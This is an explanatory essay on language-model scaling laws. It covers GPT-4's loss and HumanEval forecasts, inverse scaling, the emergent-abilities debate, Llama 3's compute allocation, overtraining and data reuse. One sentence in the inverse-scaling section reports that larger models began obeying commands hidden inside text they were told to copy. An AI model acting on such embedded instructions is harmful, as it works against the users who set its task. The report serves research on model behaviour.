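DeepMind used a scaling law to decide how large Chinchilla should be, while OpenAI used scaling laws to forecast how GPT-4, released in March 2023, would score once trained. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts, one of the final loss and one of success on programming problems. It does not disclose the model's size, its training compute or how OpenAI built the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how the company divided its budget.

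A developer can try many settings on a small model, but OpenAI considered extensive tuning infeasible for a run as large as GPT-4's. It therefore developed infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably as models grow. It could check this predictability by forecasting GPT-4's results from smaller runs and comparing the forecasts with the actual results.

### The loss on OpenAI's own code

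OpenAI fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

which is L(C) = E + K/C^κ in different letters. The exponent b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss.

Leaving out the constant c can make a long extrapolation predict too low a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true curve is L = 0.5C^−0.1 + 1, where C is the fraction of the final run's compute. A run with a hundred-millionth of the compute has a loss of 4.15, one with a ten-thousandth has 2.26, and the full run has 1.50. A researcher who fitted a power law without the constant to the two small runs would predict 1.22 for the full run.

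OpenAI's small runs used the same methodology as GPT-4 and at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company made its prediction shortly after the large run started, without using partial results. It reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but gives no figure for the error.

The validation set came from OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not in the training data, so the overlap that Hoffmann and colleagues warned of with Chinchilla was not a concern. OpenAI describes the codebase as convenient and large, and it used its own code again for loss figures it published in 2026. But one company's code is a narrow sample of text. An accurate forecast of the loss on it is much weaker evidence about how GPT-4 would do on medical advice or French prose than about how well it would predict that code.

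### The score on programming problems

OpenAI also wanted to forecast something easier to interpret than a loss. It chose HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and automatic tests check them. The *pass rate* on a problem is the proportion of a model's attempts that pass. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found that an approximate power law held for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

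−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = αC^−k

E_P is an average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants.

OpenAI presents the relation as an empirical finding. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar one from the scaling law for loss, which explains why the logarithm helps. A correct program is a sequence of tokens, so the chance of producing it is the product of the chances of producing each token. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and minus the logarithm of a token's probability is simply the loss on that token. If all these losses fall towards zero as power laws in model size N with the same exponent, so does their sum:

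−ln(pass rate) = cN^−a

The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than any other. Programming problems usually have many correct solutions, so the derivation is at best approximate for HumanEval.

A small model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a −ln(pass rate) of 6.9. If this number falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 0.8%, then to 3.4%, 9.4% and 19%. The pass rate seems to rise suddenly, although its logarithm shrinks by the same proportion at each step.

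To use this regularity, researchers have to measure very low pass rates, which takes thousands of attempts per problem. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI restricted the fit to a set of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once, given a large number of attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

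The published plot shows the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. It also warns that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

A benchmark score is usually an average pass rate, which can differ greatly from the rate implied by an average of logarithms. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is about 45%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score on the whole of HumanEval, which was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

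The exclusions are a more serious limit, because a forecast would be most informative for the problems that small models never solve, and those problems provide no data for the fit. Even where small models occasionally succeed, a thousandfold gap in compute may be too wide. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried the same kind of curve on school mathematics problems and got reliable forecasts only from runs that used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

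### Hindsight neglect and the Inverse Scaling Prize

OpenAI acknowledges that some capabilities "remain hard to predict" and gives the example of a task called hindsight neglect. The prompt contains ten worked examples in which people who take good bets win and people who take bad bets lose. The model must then judge whether David was right to take a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, which he won. The correct answer is no, because the expected result was a loss of $46.70, but a model that has learned from the examples that winners chose well will answer yes.

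The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023, *Inverse Scaling*) tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes but no grand or second prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world.

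"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" suggests four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. They may rely more on memorised text than on the prompt, so that a model asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" writes "fonder" instead. They may imitate human mistakes in the training text, such as common logical fallacies. They may learn an easier, similar task before the intended one, for example by answering a question as if the word "not" were missing. Or they may pick up a misleading pattern from correct examples, as in hindsight neglect. Small models often miss these patterns and answer roughly at random, which gives them a better score.

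On hindsight neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% for GPT-4. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further fall. GPT-4 did not reverse every such trend. McKenzie and colleagues report that it achieved near-perfect accuracy on a test of valid deduction, where earlier large models had usually scored close to zero, but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the memorised quotations.

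Reversals were common. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven winning tasks improved again in large enough models, and that a single worked example in the prompt removed the downward trend on all of them. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the largest models still did worse than small ones on some tasks counted as reversals. They also found a harmful reversal, in which models got better at copying out sentences as instructed as they grew, but beyond about 10^21 operations began obeying commands hidden inside those sentences.

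The phenomenon persists in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger open models do worse than smaller ones. These make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. Some reversals will occur by chance when researchers check many problems.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

A related dispute concerns scores that stay flat and then rise as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and infer that extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict it. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or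 fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

One of their cases shows how flat scores can mislead a developer choosing an architecture. GPT-3 performed at chance on a test of word meaning in context, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. They suggested training a similarly large model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model without major architectural changes, later scored above chance.

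Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, such as requiring a model to get twenty tokens in a row right. If a problem takes ten steps and each independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting all ten right is p^10.

| Success per step (p) | Average steps right | All ten right (p^10) | −ln(p^10) |
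|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 10.7% | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 34.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the all-or-nothing score goes from about 3% to 35%, while the average number of correct steps only goes from seven to nine. A small test exaggerates the jump, because a model with p = 0.6 will probably solve none of 100 problems and so appear to lack the ability altogether. OpenAI's logarithm was useful because it turns the tenth power into ten times the loss per step, as the last column shows.

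Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the tokens that needed changing to correct each answer, the jumps disappeared and performance improved steadily. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-bench, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model's top choice was correct. They also produced apparent jumps in image classifiers by requiring several correct answers in a row.

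This is good evidence that a score can jump without an abrupt change in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also could not query several of the models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla.

Their explanation does not solve the practical problem, because users often need the whole answer to be right. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) gives the example of 15 + 23, where an answer of 37 is no more useful than any other wrong answer. Wei accepted that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it could predict the strict score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. OpenAI's coding forecast is arguably a partial counterexample, since each program either passes its tests or fails, but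 the forecast was accurate on problems that small models already solved occasionally.

Exact-match and partial-credit scores can differ widely on the same task. *StepBench* (2026) tests whether models can put the steps of a procedure in order. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, got the exact order 86.8% of the time with two steps and 33.1% with nine or more, while its partial-credit score fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. Exact matching can also mark a valid answer wrong, because some steps can safely change places. Which score is better depends on what the user will do with the answer.

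By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability, p, and that the model never corrects an error. The model then has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A developer looking only at short tasks would see smaller and smaller gains, and might stop investing just as long tasks became feasible. Models that check their own work break the second assumption, so they may do better than the formula suggests.

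To forecast a long task this way, a developer has to know its steps. Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), argues that people often cannot break a complex task into predictable parts before they have solved it, so even with a precise loss forecast they may not be able to predict which new tasks a larger model will solve. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models place on wrong options. A model can raise the probability of the right option from 20% to 30% and still start getting the question wrong, because the probability of a wrong option has risen from 15% to 35%.

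### What experiments in 2025 and 2026 added

Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their *random seed*, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the proportion of successful models rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. Anyone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump in ability, depending on the seeds.

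The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring rule doesn't fully explain them. They found a similar split on MMLU among 80 copies of a half-billion-parameter language model, after resetting its final layers and training them again from different seeds. Some copies failed to learn the answer format and scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the copies' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, with no sign of the two groups.

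Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the network by studying open models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring saved versions of the model, usually 1,000 training steps apart. Strict scoring did not create these jumps, because probability is a continuous measure. The jumps coincided with changes in *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. The version saved just before a jump gained most of the new ability when the researchers copied the new attention patterns into it.

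Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, and on the repetition task all ten seeds succeeded at the two largest sizes. Randomness may therefore matter little for abilities well within a large model's reach, but it could still matter for those at the limit of its reach, since the largest training run happens only once. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

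### What OpenAI used the forecasts for

OpenAI tested its predictions against the final run "to increase confidence in our training". A loss well above the curve would have suggested that something had gone wrong, such as a setting that worked in small models but not in a very large one. The forecasts served this purpose even though they covered only the company's own code and part of one benchmark. OpenAI believed that knowing a model's capabilities before training could improve decisions about safety and deployment, so it planned to register predictions for more capabilities before future runs.

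OpenAI tested the finished model on professional exams, on MMLU questions in 26 other languages, and on 5,214 prompts from users, where human raters preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. It did not offer either forecast as a guide to everything people would use GPT-4 for. OpenAI used the forecasts in place of tuning at full scale, which it could not do anyway, and there is no sign that they displaced these tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether tests or predicted loss decided the training data, because OpenAI kept those choices secret.

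GPT-4's results varied widely, even within programming. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was in the bottom 5%. OpenAI had accurately forecast how well it would write short Python functions, but those forecasts did not predict its low contest rating.

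## Llama 3: counting serving costs and forecasting a benchmark

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta disclosed Llama 3's size and training compute, along with the experiments behind them. OpenAI had kept both figures secret for GPT-4. Meta's allocation was the most fully documented of its time at this scale. Meta trained three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It chose the size of the largest from predicted loss, as DeepMind had with Chinchilla, and deliberately overtrained the two smaller ones.

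### How Meta arrived at 405 billion parameters

Meta's budget for the largest model was 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 65 times Chinchilla's. To divide it, Meta used Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget method, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations. The resulting power law gave the best number of tokens for any budget:

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

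Extending this line to the full budget gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The full budget was 3,800 times the largest experimental one, so even rounding the exponent changes the result noticeably. The printed exponent gives only 10.5 trillion tokens, while reaching 16.55 trillion requires an exponent of about 0.538. Czech and colleagues recovered 0.537 from the published data points.

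Meta noticed that the loss valleys became flatter as budgets grew. In the loss formula, moving a given share of compute from data to parameters raises the reducible loss by a similar percentage at every budget, but a large model has less reducible loss, so the same percentage is a smaller increase. Meta concluded that small departures from the best split would hardly matter, and trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

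That is 39 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the rule of thumb that developers took from Chinchilla. The same line gives about 23 tokens per parameter at the largest experimental budget, but tokens grow slightly faster than parameters along it, so the ratio almost doubles over the extrapolation.

### From compute to a benchmark score

Meta also wanted to forecast how well the model would do on benchmarks, and it did so in two steps.

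The first step predicts a model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers. Meta fitted a straight line relating this loss to training compute, using only its own small models. The second step converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near the level of guessing while the loss is high, climbs steeply as the loss falls, and flattens as it approaches 100%.

Small models are mostly on the lower part of that curve, so they provide little information about the top. To fit the rest of the curve, Meta added its earlier Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of Llama 3's compute. Those models had a different tokenizer and training text, so Meta was assuming that a given loss on the answers corresponds to the same accuracy whatever text the model was trained on.

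The table uses invented numbers for a test with four options per question. The loss falls by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in compute, and accuracy is 25% + 75%/(1 + e^(10(loss − 0.6))).

| Training compute | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.90 | 29% |
| 10^21 | 0.80 | 34% |
| 10^22 | 0.70 | 45% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.34 | 95% |

The losses lie on a straight line, but a straight line through the first three accuracies would predict the fourth poorly.

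Meta showed the result for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It called the forecast "quite accurate" and said it only slightly underestimated the final score, but gave no figure for the error. After post-training, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% and the 70-billion-parameter model 94.8%, so the forecast was for the flat top of the curve, where accuracy is fairly insensitive to errors in the predicted loss. In the invented example, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss changes the accuracy by 3 points at a loss of 0.34, but by 9 points at 0.60. A result on one benchmark near its ceiling is weak evidence of how well the method would work on others.

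### Benchmarks and the training text

Meta used a similar method to choose its mixture of training text. For each candidate mixture, it trained several small models to predict how a large one would perform. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and tested it on key benchmarks. The final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta set the multilingual share by experiment, weighing scores on English benchmarks against scores on multilingual ones.

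For small specialised datasets, a full set of scaling experiments would have taken too much compute. Instead, Meta took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset, while reducing the learning rate to zero. Meta then used the change in performance to judge how useful the dataset was.

A related experiment shows how such tests can mislead. Meta finished training the 8-billion-parameter model on the practice problems that accompany two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Its scores on held-out problems improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. A developer who tested only the small model would have overestimated the data's value for the large one, so choosing data by benchmark scores also involves extrapolation.

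Predicted loss determined the size of the largest Llama 3 model, and benchmark results influenced the choice of its training data.

### Training a small model for longer

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. According to Meta's fitted line, the best use of the same training compute would have been a model with about 60 billion parameters, trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter article about the release, puts the compute-optimal amount of text for an 8-billion-parameter model at 200 billion tokens. It also quotes Meta's explanation that larger models could match the small ones with less training compute, but small models "are generally preferred because they are much more efficient during inference" (when answering users). Both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models were still improving at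 15 trillion tokens.

The small Llama 3 model took about 22% more compute to train than Chinchilla. With a ninth of the parameters, it scored 69.4% on MMLU after post-training, against Chinchilla's 67.6%. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that the small model would do worse, with a loss of 2.02 against Chinchilla's 1.97. But the formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text, and Meta credits much of its progress to better and more varied data. Post-training probably also raised the small model's score.

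Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when a smaller model pays off. Processing a token for a user takes only the 2N operations of a prediction. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and then processes T tokens for users over its lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT

T includes both the text users send and the text the model writes. Sardana and colleagues looked for the N and D that minimize this total for a given loss.

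Take a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and replace it with one half the size that has the same predicted loss. The refitted constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* give these figures:

| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.0815 | 0.1037 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.0752 | 0.0530 |
| Predicted loss, including E | 1.974 | 1.974 |
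| Training tokens | 1.40 trillion | 3.65 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.88 × 10^23 | 7.66 × 10^23 |
| Compute per served token | 1.4 × 10^11 | 0.7 × 10^11 |

Halving the model's size adds 0.022 to the loss. Offsetting this with more text takes 2.6 times as many training tokens and 30% more training compute, or 1.78 × 10^23 additional operations. The smaller model then uses 7 × 10^10 fewer operations per served token, so its total compute for training and serving falls below the larger model's after about 2.5 trillion served tokens. After 10 trillion, it is 26% lower.

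The best size follows from a small change to the earlier condition for a compute-optimal split. Minimising 6ND + 2NT for a fixed loss gives

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β)(1 + T/3D)

When T = 0, this is the old condition. As T grows, the left side must be larger relative to βB/D^β, so the best model is smaller and trained on more text. For 10 trillion served tokens at this loss, the best model has between 34 and 35 billion parameters. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds the original model's entire reducible loss, so by this formula no amount of text would bring the smaller model to the same loss.

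The result is sensitive to the constants. With those published by Hoffmann and colleagues, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only 2.4 trillion tokens and 16% less training compute than the larger one. It would save compute even before serving began, because under those constants 70 billion parameters were already too many for the budget.

The developer also has to guess T before training begins. In one of Sardana and colleagues' examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 100 billion tokens. The plan should change only slightly, to a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18% more text. If the developer instead wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of total compute. A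 model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers will reach a large T sooner.

Compute saved in serving can also offset the error that Czech and colleagues found in Llama 3's allocation. Their direct fit implies a model of roughly 600 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By that fit, Meta's choice wasted 6.5% of the training compute, but it produced a smaller model, which takes less compute to serve. The saving would equal the waste after about 7 trillion served tokens.

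### Whether overtrained models remain predictable

The worked example assumes that the loss formula still holds when a model trains on much more text than usual. Most of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. The 35-billion-parameter model in the example has 104, at the edge of that range, and Meta's smallest model is far outside it.

Sardana and colleagues tested this with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at the highest ratio, which only the smallest model reached, and average benchmark scores rose with the ratio. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of training on more text. Even when fitted to all the runs, the formula described the smallest model's longest runs poorly. A developer who uses ordinary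 runs to plan overtraining will therefore probably need more tokens than predicted.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, got better forecasts by including an overtrained model in the fit. Writing M for the ratio D/N and assuming α = β, they turned the loss formula into

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)C^−η

where η = α/2, and a and b are constants. The ratio M affects only the part in brackets. At a fixed ratio, loss therefore falls with compute at the same rate however overtrained the models are, but from a higher starting point. With α = 0.3, training at 32 times the best ratio raises the reducible loss by about 14%, which takes 2.4 times the compute to offset.

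"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" describes 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text. A scaling law fitted to five small runs, one of them heavily overtrained, predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which is 32 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. Together, the small runs used 1/300 of the compute of the larger run.

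An exponential curve related the average error on 17 benchmark tasks to the loss. Fitted with a twentieth of the compute used to train the target, a compute-optimal model with 6.9 billion parameters, the curve predicted that model's average error to within one percentage point. The 17 tasks were chosen from 46 because a model with 154 million parameters already beat guessing on them by 10 points. Errors on individual tasks were harder to predict, and the relation holds only among models trained on the same text. An average over tasks that small models can do is useful for checking that overtraining has not harmed performance, but a weak basis for choosing what a model should be good at.

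The Marin team's open Delphi models, released in 2026, follow a compute-optimal recipe. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of its final loss, using a three-hundredth of that run's compute. The team also applied a two-step method like Meta's to MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* warns that the recipe ignores serving costs and that a smaller, overtrained model may be preferable for heavy use.

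Other developers also overtrain. Kimi K2, an open model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, has 32.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 475 tokens per active parameter, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The Laguna developers used Kimi K2 to check their scaling law for the learning rate. The law gave 3.5 × 10^−4, whereas Kimi K2's developers had used 2 × 10^−4, and the Laguna developers treat the comparison as only suggestive.

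Developers who move away from the compute-optimal ratio may also need a different formula. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fits poorly across a broad range of training set-ups, and that a version in which the effects of model size and data interact extrapolates better.

### When text runs short

Overtraining requires more text, which is not available for many languages and specialised subjects. Developers then have to reuse the text they have. Each full pass through the training text is called an *epoch*.

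Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. A few repeats did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe this, they replaced D in the loss formula with an effective number of tokens:

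D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. The total never exceeds 16, however many times the text is repeated. The group made a similar adjustment for models too large for their data and concluded that, as compute grows, the number of epochs should increase slightly faster than the number of parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, the model sized by their law had 27% fewer parameters and a lower loss than the one sized by Hoffmann and colleagues' law.

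Their formula cannot describe *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for it. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text. They fitted their law to hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs, and concluded the opposite, that beyond a certain budget a developer should use a larger model and fewer epochs.

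To test this, they trained the model that each law recommended. The table gives the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The last column is the average loss over 19 benchmark tasks. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| How the law treats repeated text | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity | Loss on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 | 1.38 |
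| Worth less each time | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 | 1.40 |
| Useful, but with an overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 | 1.34 |

The largest model did best on both perplexity and the tasks. Of the other two, the one with the better perplexity did slightly worse on the tasks. The same thing happened at half the budget. The gaps are small enough to be chance, but perplexity and task performance can rank two allocations differently.

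The best split also depends on settings that are not in the formula. When Lovelace and colleagues increased *weight decay*, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, from 0.1 to 1.0, the penalty for repeating data fell by about 70%. A developer who uses the stronger setting can therefore repeat data more times.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, allowed for a second way to stretch a limited supply of text, which is to have another model paraphrase it. They wrote the data term as

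B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here D is the fresh text, D′ is the repeated or paraphrased text, and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one. They estimated η from models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, with 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. The experiments took more than 250,000 hours on H100 chips.

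Their law lets the limit on the value of repetition vary instead of holding it constant. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that endless repetition is worth about 14 extra copies of the text to a model with 30 million parameters, but only about 4 to one with 600 million. Paraphrasing helped the smallest models more than repetition did, and larger models less. Extrapolated to larger sizes, the law supports the common advice to use four epochs, but only for models of around 3 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter. It implies that larger models, or those with more fresh text, should repeat less.

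These recommendations extrapolate well beyond the models that Qin and colleagues trained. When they fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger, the typical error was about 8%. For comparison, the loss difference between Gopher and Chinchilla was about 3% by the printed Chinchilla formula. The direction of the advice seems more reliable than the numbers, since Lovelace and colleagues also found that larger models gain less from repetition. Qin and colleagues also found that benchmark performance followed validation loss along a single curve, whether the models were trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text.

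### Choosing what to minimise

The advice for scarce text conflicts with the advice for heavy use. In Lovelace and colleagues' comparison, the 2.2-billion-parameter model had the lowest loss, but it takes about three times as much compute per served token as the 700-million-parameter one. A developer with a small collection of legal texts and millions of expected users might reasonably prefer the smaller model despite its higher loss. The developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much loss the smaller model adds, but not to decide whether the saving is worth it.

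Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens because it expected people to want a model that is cheap to run. That choice did not follow from its fitted scaling law. Meta also built a standard dense model, instead of one that activates only some of its parameters for each token, because it prioritized stable training.

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, argues that a scaling result supports a decision only if it measures what the developer cares about and counts the costs the developer will pay. Qin and colleagues, for example, leave out the compute used to write the paraphrases, and a developer without an existing collection would have to supply that compute. In Emadi's account, the aim is to meet a task's quality requirement at the lowest total cost, including any updates and checking systems. Sardana and colleagues'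 calculation has the same form but uses pretraining loss as a proxy for quality. A company that answers medical questions would still have to test both models on medical questions before replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 35-billion-parameter one of equal predicted loss.

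## How often benchmark scores follow a predictable curve

Meta published its benchmark forecast for a single test, and Gadre and colleagues forecast the average score on 17 tasks chosen from 46. A developer who wants to base decisions on task scores needs to know how often scores on individual tasks can be forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks and found that scores followed a predictable curve on 18 of them (39%).

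### What counted as predictable

Lourie and colleagues trained no new models for this count. Gadre and colleagues had released the losses and task scores of their models, and had proposed the curve

y = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where y is the error rate on a task, L is the validation loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. If the curve holds, plotting the error against e^(−γL) gives a straight line, which a researcher can extend from small models to large ones. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a transformation of this kind. Their main text gives no numerical cut-off for "close", so someone else looking at the same plots might arrive at a somewhat different count.

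The other 28 tasks departed from the line in five ways. As the loss fell, scores stayed flat on some tasks, got worse on some, and changed direction partway on others. Some tasks had scores that scattered too widely to show a clear curve. On what the paper calls "breakthrough" tasks, scores stayed low and then climbed along an S-shaped curve.

Whether a breakthrough should count as a failure is debatable. Meta deliberately fitted an S-shaped curve, and a forecaster who does the same could count more than 18 tasks as predictable. Lourie and colleagues exclude these curves because they are hard to extrapolate, especially when all the small models are on the flat part. In their preprint, they described the 39% as a "close fit to linear scaling laws". In the published version, they called it "predictable scaling", which is broader than what they measured.

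### How a change of validation text reverses a comparison

Even a clean curve may hold only for one choice of validation text. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. Lourie and colleagues compared the two groups on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on code in 100 programming languages.

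A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a good deal of code and C4 very little. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Training text and model | Loss on C4 | Loss on code | CoQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, smaller | 3.2 | 2.8 | 20% |
| C4, larger | 2.8 | 2.4 | 35% |
| RedPajama, smaller | 3.2 | 1.6 | 25% |
| RedPajama, larger | 2.8 | 1.2 | 40% |

At equal loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama score five points higher on CoQA than those trained on C4. But plotting the same scores against code loss makes C4 look like much the better training text, because the larger C4 model scores 35% with a code loss of 2.4, while the smaller RedPajama model scores only 25% with a code loss of 1.6.

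This undermines comparisons between training texts more than forecasts for a single training text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that are trained on the same mixture of text and reach the same loss have similar capabilities, even when their architectures differ, though the curve from loss to capability is not always predictable or even monotonic. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an exception, an experiment in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks.

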